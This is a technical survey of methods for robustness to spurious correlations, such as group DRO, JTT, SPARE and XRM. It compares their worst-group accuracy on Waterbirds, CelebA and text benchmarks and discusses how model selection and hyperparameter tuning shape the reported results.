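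Group DRO remains a standard baseline, but newer methods often beat it. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports that group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 86.5% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 93.5% and 92.0% for CPT, a 2024 method that also uses group labels and has higher average accuracy. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists group DRO at 91.6% on Waterbirds, close to DFR's 92.3%, but about 6 points behind DFR on MetaShift and 11 behind on NICO++. The two papers were published a month apart, yet their results for group DRO differ by five points on Waterbirds and 13 on MetaShift (80.3% and 67.1%), so a small lead over group DRO in such tables is weak evidence that a method is better.

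With very little data, group DRO is also hard to tune. Delzer and Bender found that validation sets with few minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable for the methods they compared, including group DRO. They applied group DRO to networks that had already finished training with ERM, whereas it is normally used from the start of training. If such a network already fits its few minority images, the group losses provide little signal for reweighting the groups.

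*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) compared several methods by training only the last layer on the same frozen ResNet-50 features.

| Worst-group accuracy, last layer only | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.0% | 41.6% |
| Group subsampling | 63.2% | 75.3% |
| Group DRO | 65.4% | 75.7% |
| DFR | 81.2% | 85.1% |

All the scores are lower than the published ones, partly because the researchers deliberately kept the feature training simple. In the table, subsampling and group DRO score nearly the same, as Idrissi and colleagues also found on datasets other than MultiNLI.

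The researchers mainly asked whether a model's uncertainty estimates are reliable for every group. The model outputs a set of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. The set includes every label whose score passes a threshold set on separate data. In one setting, with a single threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group closed most of these gaps without retraining. In one case it brought plain ERM to 85.4% on the worst group, about the same as DFR with a shared threshold (85.0%). With separate thresholds, the choice of training method changed the worst group's figure by at most 2.4 points.

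However, sets with both labels always contain the right answer, so they give no information about the bird. Robust training still tended to help here by making the worst group's sets smaller. Using separate thresholds also requires knowing or predicting the background of each new image, which isn't necessary for a classifier trained with group DRO.

Researchers have also applied group DRO to language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same objective on reasoning problems, with groups defined by difficulty instead of by a spurious attribute. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tests group DRO on a task where the model predicts codes and sub-codes. Standard group DRO lowered the average group loss relative to ordinary fine-tuning, but its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by 2.1 points for codes and 1.4 for sub-codes.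 Group DRO controls only the loss, and a lower loss in every group does not ensure better predictions. A modified weighting rule raised both F1 scores by 1.1 points.

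## Finding minority examples without group labels

Reweighting, subsampling and group DRO all need a group label for every training example. People have to add these labels by hand, which for CivilComments means recording every identity each comment mentions. Other methods use a model's mistakes to guess which examples belong to minority groups, because a model that relies on a shortcut tends to misclassify those examples.

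*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* works out how good this clue is in a simple case. Suppose the shortcut gives the right label for a share $\rho$ of the examples, and the model departs from the shortcut in a small share $\epsilon$ of each group. It then misclassifies $\epsilon$ of the majority and $1-\epsilon$ of the minority, so the minority's share of its mistakes is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

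With $\rho = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority examples make up 72% of the misclassified examples, although they are only 5% of the training set. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ they would make up 32%, because the majority groups are so large that even a low error rate in them produces many mistakes.

Training errors no longer help identify minority examples once the model fits nearly every training example, as the 2019 networks of Sagawa and colleagues did. A method therefore has to stop the model from fitting the minority examples, or find another way to identify them afterwards.

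### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes the first course. It works as follows.

1. Train a first model with ERM for $T$ epochs, few enough that it still makes mistakes on the training set.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. This is the error set $E$.
3. Train a second model with ERM on a dataset that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once. Its loss is
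$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$
4. Choose $T$, $\lambda$ and the usual training settings by the second model's worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The last step needs group labels, but only for the validation set, and the method is sensitive to that step. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for JTT and four other methods, all tuned this way.

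| Worst-group accuracy, 2021 | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It closed about half of the gap on MultiNLI and nearly all of it on CivilComments, where balancing the two classes also does about as well as group DRO. Average accuracy fell most on CelebA, from 95.6% with ERM to 88.0%.

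### What the first model got wrong

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was, which is enough to reconstruct the rest of the set. The full set has about 257 images. The last column below shows what the second model would train on with $\lambda = 50$, a value chosen for illustration.

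| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of training set | Share with $\lambda = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 73.0% | 21% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | 3.8% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 22.0% | 44% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 14% |

The two minority groups together made up about 46% of the set, compared with the 72% that the formula gives. The formula assumes the same error rate in both majority groups, but the first model misclassified about 13% of the waterbirds on water and almost none of the landbirds on land. Landbirds are the more common class, and the model was biased towards predicting them.

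The set was still useful because it left out nearly all the landbirds on land, which make up most of the training data. With $\lambda = 50$, the background would match the label in about 65% of the reweighted data, down from 95%.

Liu and colleagues found that removing even the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. They suggest that these images matter because waterbirds are the rarer class. Another possible reason is that, with $\lambda = 50$, removing them would leave more than three landbirds for every waterbird among the pictures of water, so water would become a shortcut for predicting landbirds. The choice of images within each group hardly mattered, since replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

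Class imbalance mattered even more on CelebA. The error set contained 94.7% of the blond men, but by the same arithmetic about three quarters of it were blond women, who belong to a majority group. Upweighting the set therefore mostly made blond people more common, and roughly doubled the share of men among them, from 5.7% to 11%. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal, the error set was a much weaker guide to the worst group. That group, neutral pairs with a negation word, was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and JTT's gain was the smallest of the four datasets.

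### The highest losses and a deliberately biased model

CVaR DRO does not need a separate first model. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples that currently have the highest loss:

$$\max_{q}\, \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

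If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, this quantity is at least as high as any group's loss. Minimising it should therefore protect every group, whatever the groups are.

In practice, the examples with the highest losses were spread across the training set. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ was 0.85%, which is the share of blond men, but the selected examples included only 13% of these men. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the selected examples varied between 1% and 10% during training, probably because the model learns the examples currently selected, so their losses fall and other examples replace them.

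Liu and colleagues tested recomputing JTT's error set while the second model trained. Frequent updates lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, to 77.1% with a new set every 10 epochs and 72.1% with one every 20. Updating every 30 or 50 epochs gave 86.8% and 88.6%, no worse than keeping the set fixed.

Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and others proposed in 2020, trains two networks side by side and makes the first one biased on purpose. If $p$ is the probability the first network gives the correct label, its loss is $(1-p^q)/q$. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the gradient of the usual log-loss. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. The network thus concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network trains with the ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

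$$\frac{\ln p_B}{\ln p_B + \ln p_D},$$

where $p_B$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities that the biased and the second network give the correct label. If $p_D$ is 0.5, the weight is 0.77 for an example with $p_B = 0.1$ and 0.13 for one with $p_B = 0.9$.

This depends on the first network staying biased throughout training. If that network starts to fit the minority examples, $\ln p_B$ approaches zero on them and they lose their extra weight. Liu and colleagues also argue that updating two dependent networks in turn tends to destabilize training.

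### Clusters of features

Another approach is to look for groups in the network's features instead of its mistakes. GEORGE, a 2020 method by Sohoni and others, trains a network with ERM, clusters the features within each class, and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. It needs no group labels, but its worst-group accuracy is only about 76% on Waterbirds and 55% on CelebA.

Features also vary for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so a clustering algorithm may separate small birds from large ones, or dark photographs from bright ones. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) addresses this by proposing candidate splits from several representations of the same examples, then testing each split in the classifier's own features. Clusters are also hard to interpret, because the algorithm only numbers them. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) replaces the numbers with logical rules that a person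 can read and reuse as group labels.

Delzer and Bender inferred group labels by clustering heatmaps, but this worked poorly when features were complex or the imbalance was severe, which is when such labels would be most useful.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler geometric test. It averages the features of each class and marks an example as a minority example if it is closer to another class's average than to its own. For example, if most circles are red and most stars are purple, a purple circle can lie closer to the average star than to the average circle. The method then balances the marked and unmarked examples in each class to estimate where the class average would be without the spurious correlation, learns a transformation that moves examples towards that point, and retrains the classifier. This raised worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points over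 ERM.

They prove that the test separates the groups in a model with a core feature $y$, a spurious feature of size $B$ that matches the label with probability $\rho$, and noise. The condition is $(2\rho-1)^2B^4 > 1$, or equivalently $(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$. The linear model in the earlier example misclassified every minority example after one step of gradient descent under the same condition, so this test can't find a shortcut too weak to cause those mistakes.

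### Outputs from the first epochs

SPARE is a method that clusters the network's outputs after only one or two epochs. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, base it on a theorem about the very start of training, when a network behaves almost like a linear model. The contribution of a spurious attribute $s$ to the score for class $c$ then grows in proportion to

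$$\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}\,\|v_s\|^2,$$

where $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with that attribute in class $c$ and in the other class, and $\|v_s\|$ is the strength of its signal. In Waterbirds the difference is 3,442 images for a land background and 873 for a water background. At equal signal strength, land would favour the answer "landbird" about four times as strongly as water favours "waterbird". That fits JTT's error set, which caught 88% of the waterbirds on land but only about 37% of the landbirds on water.

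Early in training, the outputs for majority examples move quickly towards the right label, while those for minority examples lag behind or move the other way. SPARE clusters the outputs within each class and samples more often from small clusters when it trains the final model. The clusters overlap if the groups are similar in size or the spurious signal is weak compared with the noise.

SPARE's worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, slightly above group DRO's 89.9% and 88.9% in the same comparison. On a five-class Colored MNIST in which colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images, SPARE scored 83.0%, JTT 74.5% and LfF 0%. But SPARE uses group labels on these benchmarks, because the researchers chose the epoch for clustering by how many minority-group validation examples clustering at that epoch caught, although they had only one or two epochs to choose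 from.

Better groups explain only part of SPARE's lead over JTT. On Waterbirds, JTT scored 83.1% with its own error set and 86.2% when it upweighted the examples that SPARE found. The remaining 5.4 points come from SPARE's sampling scheme, applied to the same groups.

### Mistakes on unseen examples

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) introduced cross-risk minimisation (XRM), the method that provides the held-out predictions in memorisation-aware training. XRM trains twin networks, each on a random half of the training set. When a network misclassifies an example from the half it wasn't trained on, XRM treats the mistake as evidence that the example belongs to a minority group.

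Ordinary training would make the twins too good for this purpose. ERM classifies well over half of the minority examples in Waterbirds correctly, so many would escape notice. XRM therefore changes the labels as training proceeds. If the twin that has not seen an example predicts some class with probability $p$, that class replaces the example's label with probability

$$\frac{p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

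where $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes this is $2p-1$, so a guess of 0.5 changes nothing and a confident mistake at 0.9 changes the label 80% of the time. Minority examples gradually acquire the labels that the shortcut predicts, and the twins rely on the shortcut more and more. At the end, XRM marks every example that either twin misclassifies by its original label. Each class then has two groups, marked and unmarked, for group DRO to use.

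XRM also chooses its settings without group labels. It picks the twins that ended with the most changed labels, and it assigns validation examples to groups the same way it does training examples. Averaged over the four standard datasets, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 80.4% with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human group labels.

XRM treats whatever the network learns fastest as spurious, but sometimes the fast feature is the right one, and better engineering cannot remove this limit. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate it with two versions of Colored MNIST with the same pooled training data. In both, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time. The versions differ only in which relation still holds in the test data.

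| Test accuracy | ERM | XRM and group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is the core feature | 37% | 71% |
| Colour is the core feature | 85% | 57% |

No method, including clustering, loss-based methods and distances from a class average, could choose correctly in both cases from the inputs and class labels alone. Each relies on an assumption about which features are spurious, and someone who knows the task has to judge whether that assumption is sensible.

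*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang) also uses held-out mistakes, but it does not divide the examples into groups. It looks for features shared by examples of different classes that the network assigns to the same class, such as a lake behind both a duck and a misclassified woodpecker. It then retrains the last layer so that these shared features no longer predict the label. The method needs class labels for the held-out data but no group labels.

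### Blurring images after training

JTT and SPARE both depend on examining the network at the right point in training. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead examines it after training, when it fits the whole training set and its losses no longer distinguish the groups. The idea is that the prediction for a memorised minority example is easier to disrupt than one that follows the rule shared by the majority.

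Kumar blurred each Waterbirds training image and checked whether the network's prediction changed. The prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the two majority groups. The test flagged 462 images, including 169 minority images, which gives a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, sampling the four resulting groups equally often.

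| Waterbirds test accuracy | ERM | Balanced by the blur test | Balanced by true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

The landbird results suggest that false alarms do more harm than Kumar argues. Kumar considers them mostly harmless because they only give some majority images extra weight. But about two thirds of the flagged landbirds were on land, so landbirds on water made up only about 9% of the rebalanced data instead of 25%, and their accuracy rose by just three points. Waterbirds on land made up about 13%, and their accuracy rose by 23.5 points.

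The neuron-removal experiments of Nanfack and Belilovsky also suggest that a network's memorisation of minority examples is fragile. But the blur test could work for a different reason. Heavy blurring removes the details of a bird and leaves the colour of the background, so it would also flip a prediction that correctly depended on the bird's shape. The test could also fail when the shortcut is a fine detail, such as a watermark, because blurring would erase it. The blur experiment covers one dataset, one training run and one amount of blur, and has no matched comparison with JTT or XRM.

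### Which labels the methods use

Papers describe many of these methods as working without group labels, but the phrase has several meanings. The table gives the group labels that each one used to train or tune the models behind the scores. It includes three methods not yet described:

- **TAB**, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, introduced, records the loss of each example in every epoch. It splits each class into two clusters of similar loss histories and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size.
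- **ExMap** (2024) clusters heatmaps of the network's decisions.
- **Neural classification trees** are the subject of *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. They send the examples that the network gets right to an "easy" branch of their class and its mistakes to a "hard" branch, then train a separate output for each branch.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
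| JTT | validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| SPARE | validation set | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 54.9% |
| XRM and group DRO | none | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| ExMap | none | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees | none | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| TAB | none | 55.9% | 40.0% |
| Blur test | none | 80.8% | not tested |

The scores come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little. TAB's scores are low partly because its experiments used a smaller network and only 15% of CelebA's training set. ERM scored 44.9% and 34.8% under the same conditions. TAB also found only about 41% of the minority examples on both datasets.

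The classification trees, from June 2026, have a practical advantage over the other methods because the finished network also outputs the branch an image belongs to, so a user can see when it treats a new image as an exception. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land. The branches stop being informative if the minority's features are easy to learn, because the network then makes too few mistakes on the minority to separate it.

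### Mislabelled and unusual examples

A model that follows the shortcut perfectly misclassifies minority examples with correct labels and majority examples with wrong ones. If 5% of the examples are in the minority and 5% of all labels are wrong at random, half of the error set is mislabelled, and JTT would repeat each of those wrong labels many times. Mislabelled minority examples agree with the shortcut, so they are not in the error set.

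Researchers who study label noise use some of the same signals to find wrong labels. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the CrossSplit method treats a confident mistake on held-out data as a sign of a wrong label. The neuron-removal test that Nanfack and Belilovsky applied to blond men also came from work on label noise. These signals identify examples whose labels the network cannot predict from general patterns, but they do not show whether the label is wrong or the pattern is spurious.

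Correctly labelled examples can also be hard for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. When Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, which has no group labels, the images it left unmarked showed planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes. The images it marked were less typical. This suggests that background colour may be a shortcut, but an unusual pose or a partly hidden animal could also cause a mistake.

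Upweighting such examples can lower accuracy when there is no shortcut to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on CUB, an image dataset of 200 bird species with no known spurious correlation. Average accuracy was 74.8% for ERM, 73.0% for TAB and 69.9% for JTT. JTT was also less accurate than ERM on the worst class, with 12.2% compared with 16.7%.

Fazla and Hashemi find the reverse problem in data that do contain a shortcut. Common scores of an example's difficulty depend largely on the spurious feature and reflect little of how hard the core feature is to recognise, so a high score may identify a waterbird on land without indicating whether the bird is clear enough to be worth repeating in training.

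### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these methods divide each class into two parts, which may not be enough when the data contain two shortcuts. Suppose a background and an object each match the label in 95% of the images, independently. Upweighting the images with a misleading background can make the background useless for predicting the label. But the object still matches the label in 95% of those images, so the model can rely on it instead.

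This happened on UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object are both shortcuts. Yang and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when one or both shortcuts pointed to the wrong class, compared with accuracy on images that have the usual correlations. "Epoch 1" and "epoch 2" refer to when JTT collected its error set.

| Drop in accuracy, in points | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
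|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, epoch 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, epoch 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| SPARE, epoch 2 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

Training JTT's first model for one more epoch reduced its dependence on the object and increased its dependence on the background. EIIL, which looks for the split of the data across which a model's predictions are least stable, showed the same tradeoff. Yang and colleagues explain that both methods find too few minority examples and have to weight them very heavily, which strengthens any other correlation among those examples. SPARE, which can form more than two clusters per class, avoided most of the problem. Its worst-group accuracy was 76.9%, about the same as the 75.2% that group DRO reached with true group labels.

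They then looked for unknown shortcuts in Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In SPARE's clusters from a few early epochs, they noticed that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. They labelled the backgrounds of both classes by hand and used these labels to tune the competing methods.

| Accuracy on minority images | Insects | Frogs |
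|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.7% | 80.8% |
| EIIL | 88.3% | 69.2% |
| JTT | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| GEORGE | 89.4% | 80.8% |
| SPARE | 92.9% | 92.3% |

JTT improved accuracy on frogs but reduced it on insects, while SPARE improved both. The frog scores are rough, however, because they seem to be based on only 26 frogs. They match 18, 21 and 24 correct answers, so SPARE's gain over ERM would be three more frogs classified correctly.

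## Why the remedies are hard to tune

Most published scores for these methods come from the best of many training runs. Researchers try different settings, such as the learning rate and weight decay, and use a score on validation data to choose the settings and the stopping point. This step, called model selection, can change worst-group accuracy more than the choice of method does. It is hard because the usual validation score favours models that rely on the shortcut, the remedies are sensitive to their settings, validation sets contain few minority examples, and researchers search settings more thoroughly for some methods than for others.

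### Choosing by average accuracy

JTT and Learning from Failure train without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose both methods' settings. They then chose the settings again using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows the worst-group test accuracy of the models chosen each way.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
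|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods did worse than ERM, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA in the same study. The comparison is a little unfair to the three methods, because Liu and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy.

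Idrissi and colleagues ran the same test on seven methods, including three that use a group label for every training example. These figures are averages over the four standard datasets.

| Worst-group accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Subsampling classes | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
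| Reweighting classes | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

ERM with group labels only for validation (73.5%) beat group DRO with group labels only for training (65.6%). Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. Having group labels only for training is artificial, since anyone who has labelled the whole training set can set part of it aside for validation. But the result suggests that someone who can label only a few thousand examples should start with the validation set.

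### What the average rewards

Minority groups make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set. With that mix of groups, a change of settings that raises minority accuracy by 19 points and lowers majority accuracy by one point leaves average accuracy unchanged. Choosing settings by average accuracy therefore rules out any change that lowers majority accuracy by more than a nineteenth of the minority's gain.

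In the group DRO runs of Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA, selecting by average accuracy would favor the run with standard settings over the run with strong weight decay. Its average accuracy was 1.2 points higher, but its worst-group accuracy was 45.6 points lower.

Tuning for average accuracy skews the settings in a fairly predictable direction. Liu and colleagues found that it typically led to weaker weight decay and more epochs. Both make it easier for a network to memorise the examples that don't follow the spurious correlation, and reweighting and group DRO have little effect once a network fits every training example.

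A network can also score high in validation and still fail almost completely on one group. Delzer and Bender chose their uncorrected networks by average accuracy on validation data that had the same correlation as the training data. On the symmetric Squares dataset, the chosen network scored 97.5% in validation but 1.8% on the worst group of the test set.

### Settings that change the result

Unlike ERM, JTT requires choosing how many epochs to train the first model and how many copies of each example it misclassifies to include in the second model's training data. Liu and colleagues varied the number of epochs from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. A first model trained too briefly also misclassifies many majority images, while one trained too long correctly classifies the minority images that JTT should identify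 from its errors.

The best settings for JTT do not carry over from one dataset to another. The best length for the first stage was 60 epochs on Waterbirds, one on CelebA and two on each text dataset. The best number of copies was 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 6 on the text datasets. On the text datasets, both values were the largest that Liu and colleagues tried, so a wider search might have improved JTT's results there.

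Learning from Failure depends on $q$, which controls how strongly its first network favours easy examples. The best values found in the search were 0.5 for both image datasets, 0.1 for MultiNLI and 0.00001 for CivilComments. As $q$ approaches zero, the first network's loss becomes the ordinary log-loss. The best model on CivilComments therefore had practically none of the deliberate bias that defines the method.

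The best value for an ordinary setting such as weight decay can also differ between methods. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues selected a weight decay of 0.0001 for ERM, 0.1 for CVaR DRO and 1.0 for JTT. A researcher who tested JTT with ERM's weight decay might conclude that it does not work, although Idrissi and colleagues, who also varied the batch size, found a JTT model with 85.6% worst-group accuracy at that weight decay. That is only about a point below the original result, so at least two very different combinations of settings work well for JTT.

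Idrissi and colleagues also compared the best of 50 settings with the fifth best for each method and dataset. The gap was 0.4 to 2.7 points for methods that used group labels in training, and 0.9 to 15.7 points for the others. The largest gap was for class reweighting on CivilComments, where the best setting scored 68.3% and the fifth best 52.6%. With a smaller search, the methods without group labels would probably have looked worse. The learning rate mattered most, and the best five settings for a method often shared it.

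The stopping point also has to be tuned, and the best one varied widely between methods. In the best Waterbirds runs, group reweighting stopped after about three epochs, group DRO after six, group subsampling after 175 and ERM after 257. Worst-group accuracy under reweighting and group DRO tended to peak early and then decline, while subsampling was steadier. Someone who checked the validation score only every ten epochs would have missed the best stopping point for reweighting and group DRO.

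### The luckiest of 50 settings

Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy avoids selecting on the wrong score, but it adds noise because the smallest group has few validation examples. Suppose 50 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% on the worst group. Some will score higher by luck, and selection picks the highest score. The next table shows the winner's average score. The last column gives the chance of picking the best setting in a different case, where one of the 50 has a true accuracy of 85%.

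| Validation examples in the worst group | Winner's score if all are truly 80% accurate | Chance of picking the one setting at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.1% | 6% |
| 133 | 87.5% | 24% |
| 642 | 83.5% | 83% |

With 133 examples, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, the setting with the highest validation score looks 7.5 points better than it is. With 20 examples it looks 17 points better, and there is a 44% chance that at least one setting scores 100%. A separate test set corrects the inflated score but cannot recover the better setting that selection missed. Choosing with 20 examples finds that setting not much more often than choosing at random, which finds it 2% of the time.

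The calculation treats the errors of the 50 models as independent. But the models are tested on the same validation images and tend to misclassify many of the same ones, so comparisons between them are more reliable than they appear in the table. However, most searches also choose among many stopping points, so they compare more than 50 candidates.

Tuning is easier in the standard Waterbirds experiments than in most real cases because their validation set is balanced across backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set. A skewed set of the same size would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133.

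### Tuning with very few minority examples

Liu and colleagues tested JTT with smaller validation sets.

| Share of validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The paper's caption places the drop at one twentieth of the validation set on CelebA, but the reported scores drop on Waterbirds. A twentieth of CelebA's validation set is 993 images, with about nine blond men. Nine examples were enough because the bad settings performed so poorly. The model chosen by average accuracy scored 40.6% on CelebA's worst group, and even a very noisy measurement can usually distinguish 40% from 80%. The three identical scores of 81.1% also suggest that the same model was selected each time. On Waterbirds, the scores do not fall steadily, so the 76.0% may partly reflect one unlucky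 sample.

Delzer and Bender had only two validation examples for each minority group in most of their datasets. They chose settings by the mean accuracy over the four groups, so classifying one more of these examples correctly raised the score by 12.5 points. For P-ClArC, which removes the direction of the spurious attribute from a layer's features, they searched over 13 layers, two classes from which to estimate the direction and two ways to estimate it, which makes 52 combinations before counting other settings. If each combination classified half of all minority images correctly, about three of the 52 would, by chance, correctly classify all four minority validation images in a symmetric dataset.

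The validation score sometimes led to the wrong choice. On the asymmetric Blond dataset, P-ClArC had the best test accuracy when applied at layer 6, but the validation score was highest at layer 1. On Squares, test accuracy and the validation score both peaked at layer 1. Delzer and Bender suggest that two examples can represent a group of simple images reasonably well, but not the variety of human faces.

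Wrong group labels in the validation set made this worse. RR-ClArC, which penalises a network's sensitivity to the spurious attribute, had a mean group accuracy of 68.7% on the symmetric Smiling dataset with true labels. With labels inferred from heatmaps, the selected model scored 57.0%. Training had produced a model about as good as the one selected with true labels, but it ranked twelfth in validation. On Follicles, Delzer and Bender found that selecting a model with inferred labels was about as arbitrary as picking one at random.

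Together, these experiments suggest that a few minority examples are enough to rule out very bad settings but far too few to find the best of several good ones.

### Five scores for plain ERM

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 6.7% to 85.5% in three studies that all used a pretrained ResNet-50. The first three rows of the table are from Sagawa and colleagues, the fourth from Liu and colleagues, and the last from Idrissi and colleagues.

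| Worst-group accuracy | Training | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | one epoch, weight decay 0.0001, batches of 128 | none, fixed settings |
| 21.3% | weight decay 1.0, batches of 128 | none, fixed settings |
| 60.0% | 300 epochs, weight decay 0.0001, batches of 128 | none, fixed settings |
| 72.6% | weight decay 0.0001, batches of 64 | best of three settings and any epoch, by worst group |
| 85.5% | about 257 epochs, weight decay 0.001, batches of 4 | best of 50 settings and any epoch, by worst group |

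After one epoch, the network classifies birds mostly by their background, and strong weight decay keeps it from fitting the exceptions later. After 300 epochs with weak weight decay, it has fitted all the exceptions and learned enough about birds to correctly classify 60% of new ones in the worst group.

Choosing by worst-group accuracy explains only some of the rest. Sagawa and colleagues also tried three combinations of learning rate and weight decay and let the stopping point vary, which raised their ERM score to only 63.7%. Liu and colleagues tried the same three combinations and got 72.6%. The 8.9-point difference is too large to be explained by sampling error in the test set alone. It may come from the smaller batches, chance in training, or both. Average accuracy does not reveal such differences. It was 97.3% for both the model with 60.0% worst-group accuracy and the one with 72.6%.

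The much wider search by Idrissi and colleagues added another 13 points, and even its fifth-best setting scored 79.4%. The five best ERM settings on Waterbirds all used small batches, which fits the theory that mini-batches favour the core feature. But the five best on CelebA all used batches of 128, so small batches are not a general remedy.

Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds depends heavily on the baseline. The lead is 79 points if both train for one epoch, 63 if both use strong weight decay, and 1.6 in the search by Idrissi and colleagues. Comparing the two methods at the same settings can be unfair, because strong regularisation is close to ideal for group DRO but severely harms ERM.

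JTT's advantage shrank in the same way. The next table shows JTT's worst-group accuracy minus ERM's in the original study and in the later comparison, where each method had 50 random settings.

| JTT's lead over ERM, in points | Original study | 50 settings each |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 14.1 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | 33.9 | −4.1 |
| MultiNLI | 4.7 | −0.1 |
| CivilComments | 11.9 | 6.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 0.6 |

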